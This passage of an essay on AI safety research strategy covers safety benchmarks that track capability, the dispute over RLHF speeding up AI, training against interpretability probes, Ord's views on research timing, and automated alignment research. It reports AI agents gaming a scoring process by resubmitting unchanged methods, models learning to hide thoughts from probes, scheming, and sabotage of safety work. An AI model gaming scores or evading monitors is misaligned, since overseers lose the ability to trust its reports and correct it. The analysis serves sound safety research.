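| Recognising everyday moral norms | ETHICS | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Answering questions used in oversight research | QuALITY | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Treating groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 | −0.15 |
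| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for cyberattacks | WMDP | −0.86 | −0.86 |

The capability tests correlated with one another at 0.675 on average, and the first four safety benchmarks tracked capability at least that closely. QuALITY is an obvious example, since forecasters in the 2022 tournament had treated it as a measure of general AI progress. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability.

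Their clearest explanation of how this happens concerns calibration, and it uses the Brier score. Let *c* be the confidence a model states and *a* the share of answers at that confidence that are right. Then

average Brier score = average of (*a* − *c*)² + average of *a*(1 − *a*).

Only the first term of the Brier score measures calibration. Suppose one model is right 60 per cent of the time and always gives its confidence as 60 per cent, while another is right 90 per cent of the time and always gives 90. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has an average Brier score of 0.24 and the second 0.09, where lower is better. Across chat models, performance on the Brier score correlated with accuracy at about 0.96, while performance on calibration error alone correlated with it at 0.20. A laboratory that reported only Brier scores could therefore claim progress on calibration just by releasing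 a more accurate model.

Ren and colleagues advise researchers to leave alone the problems that larger models will solve anyway and work on those that persist or get worse as models grow, such as sycophancy. This advice is useful as long as these trends continue.

### Why the correlations do not show a cause

These figures cannot show whether safety research made AI more capable, because the study compared different models with one another rather than the same model before and after safety work. Larger models did better on both kinds of test, and the correlations with computing power are about as high as those with capability, so scale could account for most of the pattern.

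A method could improve safety or capability without changing the correlation between a safety benchmark and capability. Suppose three models score 40, 50 and 60 on truthfulness, and a new method adds 5 points to each without affecting their other abilities. They now score 45, 55 and 65. The method improved only safety, but the ranking is the same, so the benchmark correlates with capability as strongly as before. Similarly, if a jailbreak defence made every model equally more capable, the low correlation between the jailbreak benchmark and capability would not change.

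Researchers have to apply a method to one model and measure the difference to find out what the method does. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems with AI evaluation, argues that a benchmark can represent a broad ability poorly and still be useful for detecting the effect of a meaningful intervention. For example, the Brier score can compare two calibration methods on a single model whose accuracy stays the same.

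### Later studies of the same question

More recent research supports the warning about particular benchmarks, but not the idea that safety in general rises with capability. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. The models' rankings on BBQ-accuracy, a well-known bias test, were closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other bias tests. Ren and colleagues had found much the same for one part of BBQ. BBQ is often the only bias test that companies report for new commercial models.

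Benchmarks meant to measure the same kind of safety often agreed only weakly. If two such benchmarks rank models differently, one may correlate with capability while the other doesn't, and "safety" has no single correlation with capability.

*PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily models use harmful tools, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's safety and its rating on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. Ren and colleagues used a different kind of correlation, but a value so near zero suggests that the models users prefer are not reliably the safest.

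*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents' scores on two knowledge tests with their behavior. Across 20 models, the knowledge scores had a correlation of 0.60 with success at customer-service tasks. Their correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44, so the more capable models tended to behave worse in those scenarios. When Wang and colleagues expanded the panel from 21 models to 40, this negative correlation weakened to −0.16, and the correlation with resisting jailbreaks rose from 0.08 to 0.34. The estimates are uncertain enough that both changes may be due to chance.

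They also give a good reason to distrust correlations from a few models. Among their first seven models, those that did better on one safety benchmark tended to do worse on another, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they repeatedly drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

Developers' choices probably also matter. Mistral Large and Amazon's Nova Pro had similar scores on a test of graduate-level science (44 and 47 per cent), but scored 0.24 and 0.75 out of 1 for not completing harmful tasks. Wang and colleagues say that none of their results shows causation, and the other studies don't show how safety research affected capability either. A strategist has to look at particular methods to find that out.

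### The dispute over learning from human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer. Developers then train the first model by trial and error to give answers that the second model scores highly.

Paul Christiano worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), a few weeks after ChatGPT made the method famous. He argued that researchers could hardly study the more difficult problems of alignment until somebody had built the basic solution and seen how it failed. More ambitious proposals, such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge, use the same ingredients.

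Christiano thought safety research had done little harm by speeding up AI, because few people work on safety, most of them aren't trying to speed up AI, and companies would have adopted RLHF once they needed it. He also thought that holding RLHF back would lead people to underestimate what their models could do, which would make later progress more abrupt. His "wild guess" was that his work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

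A critic in the comments was baffled by this. ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and he believed RLHF was the only substantial difference between it and the older GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT led to about $10 billion in extra AI investment.

The two then found that they disagreed less than they had thought. The critic was counting all AI spending, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023, so $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano agreed this was plausible, and guessed that releasing ChatGPT had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks. The critic guessed eight to 16 weeks, because he thought the new money was aimed more directly at AGI than most AI spending. He had credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, which would mean that RLHF brought AGI forward by at least four to eight weeks.

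Under the race model, RLHF research was worthwhile if it brought safety forward by more than a few days, using Christiano's figures, or by more than a month or two, using the critic's. They argued about how much the research sped up capability, but neither gave a figure for how much it sped up safety.

Their main disagreement was about what would have happened without this research. Christiano thought that training ChatGPT to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect. He thought it mattered much more that OpenAI had trained it to talk directly with users and made it easy for far more people to try, when the public hadn't appreciated how good language models had become. The critic thought imitation was much worse at stopping a chatbot from saying things that would embarrass its owner. He also pointed out that Anthropic, which had many of the same people, was the only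 other capability-focused laboratory that had set up its own RLHF system.

There were two pieces of evidence on whether RLHF works better than imitation, both weak. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that people had rated highly, and trained its successor, text-davinci-003, with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement, although OpenAI may have changed other things too. The second piece of evidence was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, which was hostile to some users. An outside observer guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and a critic took its behaviour as a sign that imitation couldn't produce a product people would pay for. Others replied that Microsoft had simply trained it badly.

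Another commenter argued that safety researchers achieved nothing by developing RLHF first if companies would have developed it anyway, and did harm if companies wouldn't have. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters, as it does in most of science, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefit. He is right that the dilemma fails, but his point about timing also counts against him, because companies got the method sooner too. He conceded that the follow-up research hadn't worked well on models of GPT-3's size. He had misjudged the scale that debate would need by a factor of about a hundred, so some of the head start was wasted.

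### Interpretability as a training signal

Researchers have usually used interpretability to monitor models, but they can also use it to train them. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes training small probes to detect from a model's internal state when it was making things up, then using the probes' outputs as the reward in further training. By the company's own account, the model made things up less often, with no unintended effects, and the probes still worked as monitors afterwards.

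If that is right, the method did not raise general ability. It could still speed up AI development, because businesses will pay more for a model that invents fewer facts.

Critics worry more that training against a probe will ruin it. *Goodfire and training on interpretability* describes the usual fear that developers will penalise bad thoughts that a detector finds, and the model will learn to have the same thoughts where the detector can't find them. A commenter on Christiano's post made a similar argument in 2023 about two models that give identical answers, one rewarded by a truth probe and the other trained to copy the first. He expected the first model to score higher on the probe, because it had been trained to do so. If training does ruin the probe, the research makes the product more attractive and damages a safety tool, which is worse than an ordinary capability externality.

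In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Don't Fight Backprop*, two Goodfire researchers agree that such techniques are immature and that developers probably shouldn't use them on the most advanced models yet. Web Directions' brief summary of the interview, which has the same title, also mentions removing the parts of a model that store memorised text to improve its general reasoning. That would be a more direct gain in capability, but the summary gives this only one line. There is little evidence that interpretability has sped up progress on the leading models, and most of what is known about this case comes from the company that developed the method.

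### Three rules for limiting the harm

Some strategists would publish less safety research. Secrecy would not have stopped ChatGPT, because OpenAI both developed RLHF and sold the product. Its researchers published their first results in 2017, but according to the critic, almost nobody else was using the method on a large scale five years later. This suggests that the product and the people who moved to Anthropic spread RLHF more effectively than the papers did. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from building on the work or finding its mistakes, as MIRI's unpublished research shows. The Web Directions summary mentions that Goodfire publishes selectively, but a company has commercial reasons to do that anyway. Withholding research makes most sense for a specific technique that rivals could use immediately and that safety researchers elsewhere don't need.

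The rule against methods that improve general performance would probably exclude the removal of memorised text. It might have allowed RLHF, because the improvement over text-davinci-002 looked modest on ordinary tasks. One commenter observed that a small difference in accuracy is a poor guide to how much money each model would make once the public started trying to abuse it. The rule would also allow Goodfire's method, if the company's account is correct. A strategist who uses the rule should therefore also ask whether the work would help a company sell a product it can't sell now.

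A third rule is to work only on what companies neglect. In 2020 Critch scored preference learning at 1 out of 10 for neglect, so a researcher following the rule would by then have chosen another topic. Critch's retrospective score for 2015 was 5. Christiano recalls that before 2017 most researchers he spoke to thought training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, so he might well have been able to start that work under the rule.

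Choosing research that companies neglect has a serious weakness, because work that nobody else is doing has the largest effect, good or bad. If a company would have produced the same result a month later, a safety researcher who produces it first can speed up AI by at most a month. If nobody else would have produced it for five years, the speedup could be much larger. Choosing neglected subjects is a good way to avoid duplicating work, but it prevents harm only when companies neglect a subject because they couldn't profit from it.

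### Evidence that would settle the dispute

In the most useful experiment on RLHF, developers would train some copies of a model with RLHF and others with the best available alternative, using the same budget, then compare their safety, their dangerous abilities and what customers would pay for them. This would show how much RLHF adds today, but not when somebody else would have thought of it. To estimate that, historians would need dated records of what researchers at Google, Microsoft and other companies were trying before ChatGPT appeared. They could also measure how long it took an unconnected group to arrive at each of many safety methods.

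The effect on investment is harder to measure because ChatGPT was released only once, which leaves no comparison case. Internal records could at least show whether executives approved larger budgets because a model had become easier to control. They might also show how often a safety result delayed a release or removed the last objection to one.

Independent researchers could test Goodfire's method by training a model against one probe, then checking for the same fault with probes that weren't used in training. If the original probe showed a large improvement and the others didn't, the model would have learned to evade the original probe. The team of five could run this check on its own deception detector before publishing the detector, and test whether models trained with it also get better at unrelated tasks.

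## Whether to do the research now or leave it for later

Paul Christiano's work on human feedback gave safety researchers a head start, but some of that head start was wasted because the models of the time were too small for the follow-up research. Waiting for larger models would have wasted less effort and left less time to find and correct mistakes. Anyone who follows local rules, or plans to change course when a signpost appears, needs that time.

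### Ord's reasons to wait and to start early

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord asks when people should work on risks that could destroy humanity's future. His main reason for waiting, which Cotton-Barratt also cites, is nearsightedness, the tendency to aim work less well at distant events than at near ones. He imagines someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe. She may then learn that another risk was more serious, that a different part of the AI problem mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. If she had waited, she would have known more about what to work on.

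Ord gives four considerations against leaving research for later. The first is course setting, which means correcting the direction of a large effort. Suppose a community is training specialists for one risk when it needs people who can work on several. If it notices after two years instead of ten, it avoids eight years of misdirected training.

Self-improvement is also more useful when it comes early. A student who takes a degree at the start of her career has more years to use it, and an organisation that becomes more efficient benefits every year afterwards. Growth means working now to get more work done later, for example by persuading other people to join. Ord thought an hour spent building a movement early on could well produce a hundred hours of later work. He expected growth to slow once the people most likely to join had done so, and warned that growing too fast could change a movement's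 values or make it collapse.

Serial depth is the number of steps that people must complete in order. If a theory needs five results, and each takes a year and depends on the one before, the theory will take at least five years no matter how many mathematicians work on it. Ord was least sure about this consideration because the business examples he knew suggested starting only a couple of years ahead.

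Toby Ord thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while work on growth or course setting might be worth ten times as much. These were rough guesses. He also relied on a survey where the median expert expected roughly human-level AI in 2040, and the median leading researcher expected it in 2050. He therefore recommended spending the next decade mainly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, then moving towards research on specific risks. That decade is over, so even on his original schedule the balance should have shifted towards direct research. Nearsightedness, the difficulty of seeing in advance which work will be useful, is also a weaker reason to wait now that researchers can experiment on capable AI systems.

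Ord allowed for some early research because it could attract academics and show whether a risk was credible. One commenter on the Global Priorities Project essay on the Effective Altruism Forum went further than Ord, arguing that people learn things from concrete research that they can't learn by theorising, and that a movement which only talks about research will attract people who like to talk about it. Another commenter, like Cotton-Barratt, argued for preparing for AI to arrive early because few others would have had time to contribute by then.

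### Planning for a wide range of dates

Twelve years later, Ord argued in *Broad Timelines* that people should plan for a wide range of dates for transformative AI and stop asking whether it is near or far off. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and that doubles the speed of scientific and technological progress. His median date is 2038, and his 80 per cent interval runs from three years to a hundred.

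Ord gives two reasons for such a wide range. Well-informed experts disagree, so someone with a narrow range must assume that many of them are wrong. Most of the experts are also unsure themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting AI soon, thinks 2028 is the most likely year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gives only a 27 per cent chance that it will exist by then. His median is 2030, and he gives more than a one in ten chance that it comes after 2050. Ord divides Kokotajlo's forecast by American presidential terms, which gives 28 per cent for the current term, 35 per cent for the next, 13 per cent for the one after and 24 per cent for later. Planning only for the most likely term would ignore 65 per cent of the probability.

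Ord warns against using this uncertainty as an excuse. A mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year can't carry on as if it won't erupt, and she can't wait until she is certain, because by then she could do little. In July 2026 Ord told Wiblin that he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months.

Like Karnofsky, he recommends giving early arrival somewhat more weight than its probability alone justifies. He thinks governments, universities and civil society give it too little weight. People who already work on AI safety may give it too much and in effect be betting on an early date.

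If AI arrives later, the world will have changed by then. Ord suggests that by 2035 a financial crash could have removed today's leading AI companies, China could lead in computer chips, and mass unemployment could have changed what voters will accept. A strategist should therefore be less keen on projects designed around today's companies and officials, and more open to proposals that politicians would reject now. She should also avoid predictions that would discredit her if nothing dramatic happened for ten years.

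If transformative AI arrives later, there is also time for slow projects, such as completing a doctorate, doing foundational research or starting a new field. Ord once thought it was too late to write another book. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and he sees a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives first, so the book's expected value is 80 per cent of what it would otherwise be. A five-year project therefore has to be only 25 per cent more valuable than one with immediate results to justify the wait. On Kokotajlo's forecast, it would have to be more than twice as valuable.

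Ord points out that a person's best option is often several times better than her second best. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years should keep it about half the time. One reason he gives for doing direct work now is that fewer people are doing it than will be later. In some cases this matters more than the risk of finishing too late.

One researcher can't prepare for every possible arrival date and doesn't need to. She can choose the project that suits her best after allowing for the chance that its results will come too late. A funder has to consider what everyone else is doing. If nearly all her applicants propose two-year projects, she may do more good by funding a ten-year one, even if she worries most about early arrival. Ord suspects that the field undervalues work that takes five years or more. He gives encouraging examples, such as the field of AI governance,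 which barely existed ten years ago and now has hundreds of practitioners. But he cites only successes and doesn't count the slow projects that came to nothing.

Ord also disagrees with minimax regret, one of the rules for spreading bets. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of the July interview, lists choosing the plan that minimises regret, instead of the one that does the most good, as a mistake. The team of five should therefore want a better reason for choosing evaluation tools than their coming out best under that rule.

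### Two models of AI-assisted research

Ord's 2014 essay was about human labour, but if AI systems will soon do most safety research, a strategist has another reason to wait. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, a 2025 forum post, describes two ways to think about this.

In the additive model, people and AI each do some of the research, and the problem is solved if the total is large enough. Suppose people produce 1 unit a year for three years, and AI then produces 50. People have contributed 3 of the 53 units, or about 6 per cent. Their work decides the outcome only if the problem needs more than 50 units and no more than 53.

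In the multiplicative model, people direct and check the AI's research, so the AI achieves more when they understand the subject better. If three years of human work make the later AI research 20 per cent more productive, AI produces 60 units instead of 50. The extra 10 units are more than three times the 3 units people produced directly. With these numbers, the indirect benefit is larger than the direct one whenever human work raises the AI's productivity by more than 6 per cent. But if people chose a misleading measure of success and made the AI's work 20 per cent less useful, they would lose 10 units, which is also more than three times what they produced directly.

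The post's readers disagreed about how to get the extra productivity. A researcher who wants AI to solve a particular problem could study that problem herself, to supervise the AI as a professor supervises a student. One reader preferred work on scalable oversight, because better ways to check AI work would help with every problem. The post's writer replied that nobody can say scientifically how much such checks reduce the chance of a catastrophe, and that finding out would take the kind of basic research the reader wanted to postpone. The reader answered that a safety team can still say whether it is equally worried about two ways of using a model.

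### Carlsmith's case for automating alignment research

In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith argues that people should try to build an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as top human experts. This should be no harder than building a safe superintelligence, because a safe superintelligence would count as an alignment MVP. An alignment MVP would also work much faster than people, which he considers essential because AI may speed up capability research too.

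The main difficulty he examines is evaluation. People can train an AI to do a task well, and trust it with that task, only if they can tell good work from bad. Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research:

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example in AI safety | Prospects for automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | They check whether a score has improved | Making a model flatter its users less often | Best |
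| Normal science | They run experiments and test predictions | Finding out how a model represents deception | Fairly good, as in physics or biology |
| Conceptual research | They think and argue about it | Judging whether a safety plan has missed a threat | Worst |

People have a poor record with conceptual research. Philosophers, for example, still disagree about centuries-old questions. A reviewer can at least consider whether a human colleague is honestly trying to get the right answer, but may have less evidence about an AI's intentions.

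Carlsmith's solution is to automate the experimental research first. AIs could then run huge numbers of experiments on ways to check conceptual work, such as debate. He thinks this has a real chance of working, but the dangers he had already raised, sabotage and too little time, remain. There might also be too few examples of good alignment research for AIs to learn from, and companies might put too little effort or computing power into the work.

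### Evidence from 2026

The strongest evidence that research can be automated comes from problems where results can be scored. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and obeying jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each problem for up to two days. They read a survey of earlier research, proposed training methods, tried them on a small model and shared the results. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and a method failed if it clearly reduced the small model's general ability.

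For all ten problems, the leading method also improved the model's score on a test that the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Training on this data raised the early version's score on an audit of the same ten problems to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released.

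Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each proposing methods for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison was unequal because the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents tried repeatedly. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scores, so luck probably raised it. Chen and colleagues say they don't treat this as a direct comparison, and note that researchers at leading companies might have done better. Two of the three authors also work with Anthropic, which makes the agents' model.

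The results give mixed support to the multiplicative model. Agents that began from a researcher's idea did not do measurably better than agents that chose their own. But the agents relied heavily on published research. On flattery, 98 per cent of their methods built on one approach from 2023. The agents closed 29.4 per cent of the gap to a perfect score with the survey of earlier research and 20.7 per cent without it, although this comes from a single run of each kind. People also chose the tests, and when agents worked towards only one test, their methods didn't carry over to others. Human work therefore seems to have made the agents more productive by providing publications and good measurements.

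Agents did much worse on questions without a score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave them the central questions of two unpublished papers. One was how far people can control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when new data no longer resemble the data a model is meant for. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and further credit for experiments. Researchers who had worked on the original papers reviewed the results and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

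The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing equipment and ran hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled those of the human researchers. But they abandoned their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers repeatedly told the agents that their papers weren't good enough, the agents added caveats instead of trying something new. Both left more than half of their $3,000 unspent. A second system, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in a similar way on one of the questions, although it spent all its money in just over two days.

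Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and they already had their own answers to the questions. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into superintelligence. They plan to repeat the experiment with newer models, which may do better.

These agents failed at the normal science that Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about, but not for the reason that worries him most, because the reviewers could easily see that the papers were bad. A safety team that received such work would reject it and lose only some time and money.

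### The handover as a plan with many conditions

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute worry that people could accept flawed work. They consider a plan in which each AI helps researchers judge whether its successor is safe. Even if no AI tries to sabotage the work, a convincing mistake at any stage could lead people to release a dangerous system.

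Some of these mistakes could come from combining sound results wrongly. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a new model is scheming, and ten studies each find evidence that is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the studies are independent, the odds against scheming are 1,024 (2¹⁰) to 1, and the chance of scheming is about 0.1 per cent. But if all ten rely on the same doubtful assumption and amount to one piece of evidence, the odds are only 2 to 1 and the chance is 33 per cent, so treating them as independent would be a dangerous mistake even if each study were correct.

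People make such errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI errors to be harder to find. Training an AI to win human approval removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves the others. An AI may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model under study that it is being tested. Copies of one model will tend to make the same mistakes, and they can produce more research than anyone has time to check. Later experiments expose such errors in most sciences, but in this field the first clear sign could be a catastrophe.

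Four of the eight conditions in Google's safety plan concern handing research to AI, so anyone who leaves the work to AI is relying on several conditions all holding. Chen and colleagues found a mild example of one condition failing when their AI agents cheated in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

Carlsmith accepts most of these dangers but finds the alternatives no more comforting. The alternatives are to hope that alignment is easy or that AI arrives late, to agree to a very long pause, or to try to create faster human researchers by copying brains into computers. He would also use automated experiments to improve the checks. Bowkis and colleagues reply that somebody must still judge what an experiment on today's models implies about a more capable one, and that nobody yet knows how to train an AI to make that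 judgement reliably. Their objection applies much more strongly to letting AI decide whether a new system is safe than to using agents to search for a better training method, since people can test the method afterwards.

### Directions to favour now

| View | What it favours now |
|---|---|
| Nearsightedness is still severe | Training people, raising money and building organisations that can turn to any problem |
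| The arrival date is very uncertain | Safeguards for early arrival, along with some projects that take five years or more |
| Human and AI research simply add up | Making AI researchers safe to use, and gaining time for them to work |
| Human work multiplies AI research | Better tests, ways to check AI research, and human expertise in the problems AI will study |
| AI should automate experiments first | Experiments on oversight, on what happens inside models, and on detecting scheming |
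| People will accept flawed AI research | Methods for combining related evidence, and trials in which reviewers look for planted errors |

Several of these views favour work on how to check research done by AI, because people need it before they can safely hand anything else over to AI. The reader who defended scalable oversight would also favour work on problems that AI will be slow to help with, such as policy and very conceptual questions. That reader would include theoretical problems too, if a few years of work could turn them into problems that AI can solve.

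For the team with three years of funding, this weakens the case for building a deception detector by hand. If a good test of detectors exists, agents may soon be able to try hundreds of designs in a few days. Chen and colleagues estimate that running the model costs about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid their human researchers. The team could instead build several tests that are hard for a bad detector to pass, keep one secret, and let agents search for the detector. Foundational theory is harder to hand over to agents and may involve many steps that must be done in order, so the team has good reason to start now if it wants that work to be useful by 2030.
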